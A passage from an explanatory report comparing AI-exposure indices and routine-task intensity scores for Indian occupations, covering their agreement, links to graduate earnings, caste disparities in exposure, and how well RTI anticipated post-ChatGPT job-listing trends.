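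The three scores rank the groups similarly, with correlations of 0.92 between the two American scores and 0.81 to 0.83 between each of them and the ILO–NASK index. Mishra takes this as some reassurance that foreign scores suit India, but the reassurance is limited because two of the scores describe American work and the third began with Polish tasks. If Indian developers spend more time testing and maintaining old software than American or Polish developers do, all three scores could be wrong in the same direction.

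Only 3.8% of employed Indians, perhaps 20 million people, are in the two highest exposure gradients of the ILO–NASK index, compared with 16.6% of employed graduates. These figures depend on an assumption, because the survey groups occupations more broadly than the index does. If one of four detailed occupations in a group is in a high gradient, Mishra counts each worker in the group as a quarter exposed. This is accurate only if the workers are evenly spread across the four occupations.

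The scores disagree much more about pay. Among salaried graduates of similar age and sex in the same district, one standard deviation more exposure goes with about 22% higher earnings on the Felten index and 20% on the β scores. The ILO–NASK index has no such straight-line relationship. Mishra fits a curve instead:

*difference in log earnings = 0.189E − 0.090E²*

where *E* is exposure in standard deviations from the average occupation. At *E* = 1, graduates earn about 10% more than at the average. At 2, the advantage has shrunk to about 2%, and at 2.78, the highest score in the data, they earn about 16% less.

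The most automatable clerical jobs are at that end of the curve. In Mishra's explanation, which draws on Autor and Dorn's work, some occupations are exposed because they use advanced abilities that AI also has, and these pay well. Others are exposed because their tasks are routine and easy to automate, and employers pay no premium for them. The Felten index gives high scores to the well-paid occupations, and the ILO–NASK index gives its highest scores to the routine ones. The pay differences probably existed long before ChatGPT, so they aren't a sign that AI has already cut clerical wages.

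Low exposure to AI can reflect disadvantage in India. A quarter of employed graduates from the Scheduled Castes and a third of those from the Scheduled Tribes, both historically excluded groups, work on farms or in elementary jobs such as construction labour. This work counts as safe from AI on every score. Software development employs 5.3% of upper-caste graduates but only 2.1% of Scheduled Caste graduates. A ministry that helped only exposed workers would overlook graduates who never got an office job, and slower entry-level hiring could make such a job even harder to get.

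### RTI's forecasts for Indian office work

The next table compares American RTI scores with the direction of the World Bank's results. Each score again covers a broad group of occupations, so accountants and lawyers have the same score.

| Occupation | RTI | Listings after ChatGPT | Did RTI point the right way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders | 2.24 | Fell behind | Yes |
| Call-centre agents | 1.41 | Fell behind | Yes |
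| Machine operators | 0.49 | Held up | No |
| Accountants | −0.73 | Fell behind | No |
| Lawyers | −0.73 | Held up | Yes |
| Software developers | −0.82 | Fell behind | No |

RTI was right about three of the six occupations, which is no better than chance, but the comparison is unfair to it because the Bank chose these occupations as clear examples of its own measures. Exposure to AI does better, but on its own it would have been wrong about lawyers. The American version of RTI can't separate lawyers from accountants or developers because it has no term for dealing with people or taking responsibility for a decision. Clients usually want to meet the lawyer who will represent them in court, whereas a developer can send finished code from anywhere.

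Routine-task intensity (RTI) is more useful for sorting workers whom an AI score has already identified as exposed. Payroll clerks and developers are both highly exposed, but the clerks' high RTI goes with lower pay and often less education, so they probably have fewer good jobs to move to. An Indian ministry with a limited retraining budget might reasonably start with them. The developers' low RTI is not a reason to keep expanding computer science courses at the old rate, since entry-level hiring could weaken long before experienced developers lose their jobs.

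The result for machine operators also calls for caution because they account for only 0.7% of the advertisements. Garment workers in Bangladesh usually find jobs through relatives or at the factory gate, so a boom or collapse in their occupation would not appear in the data.
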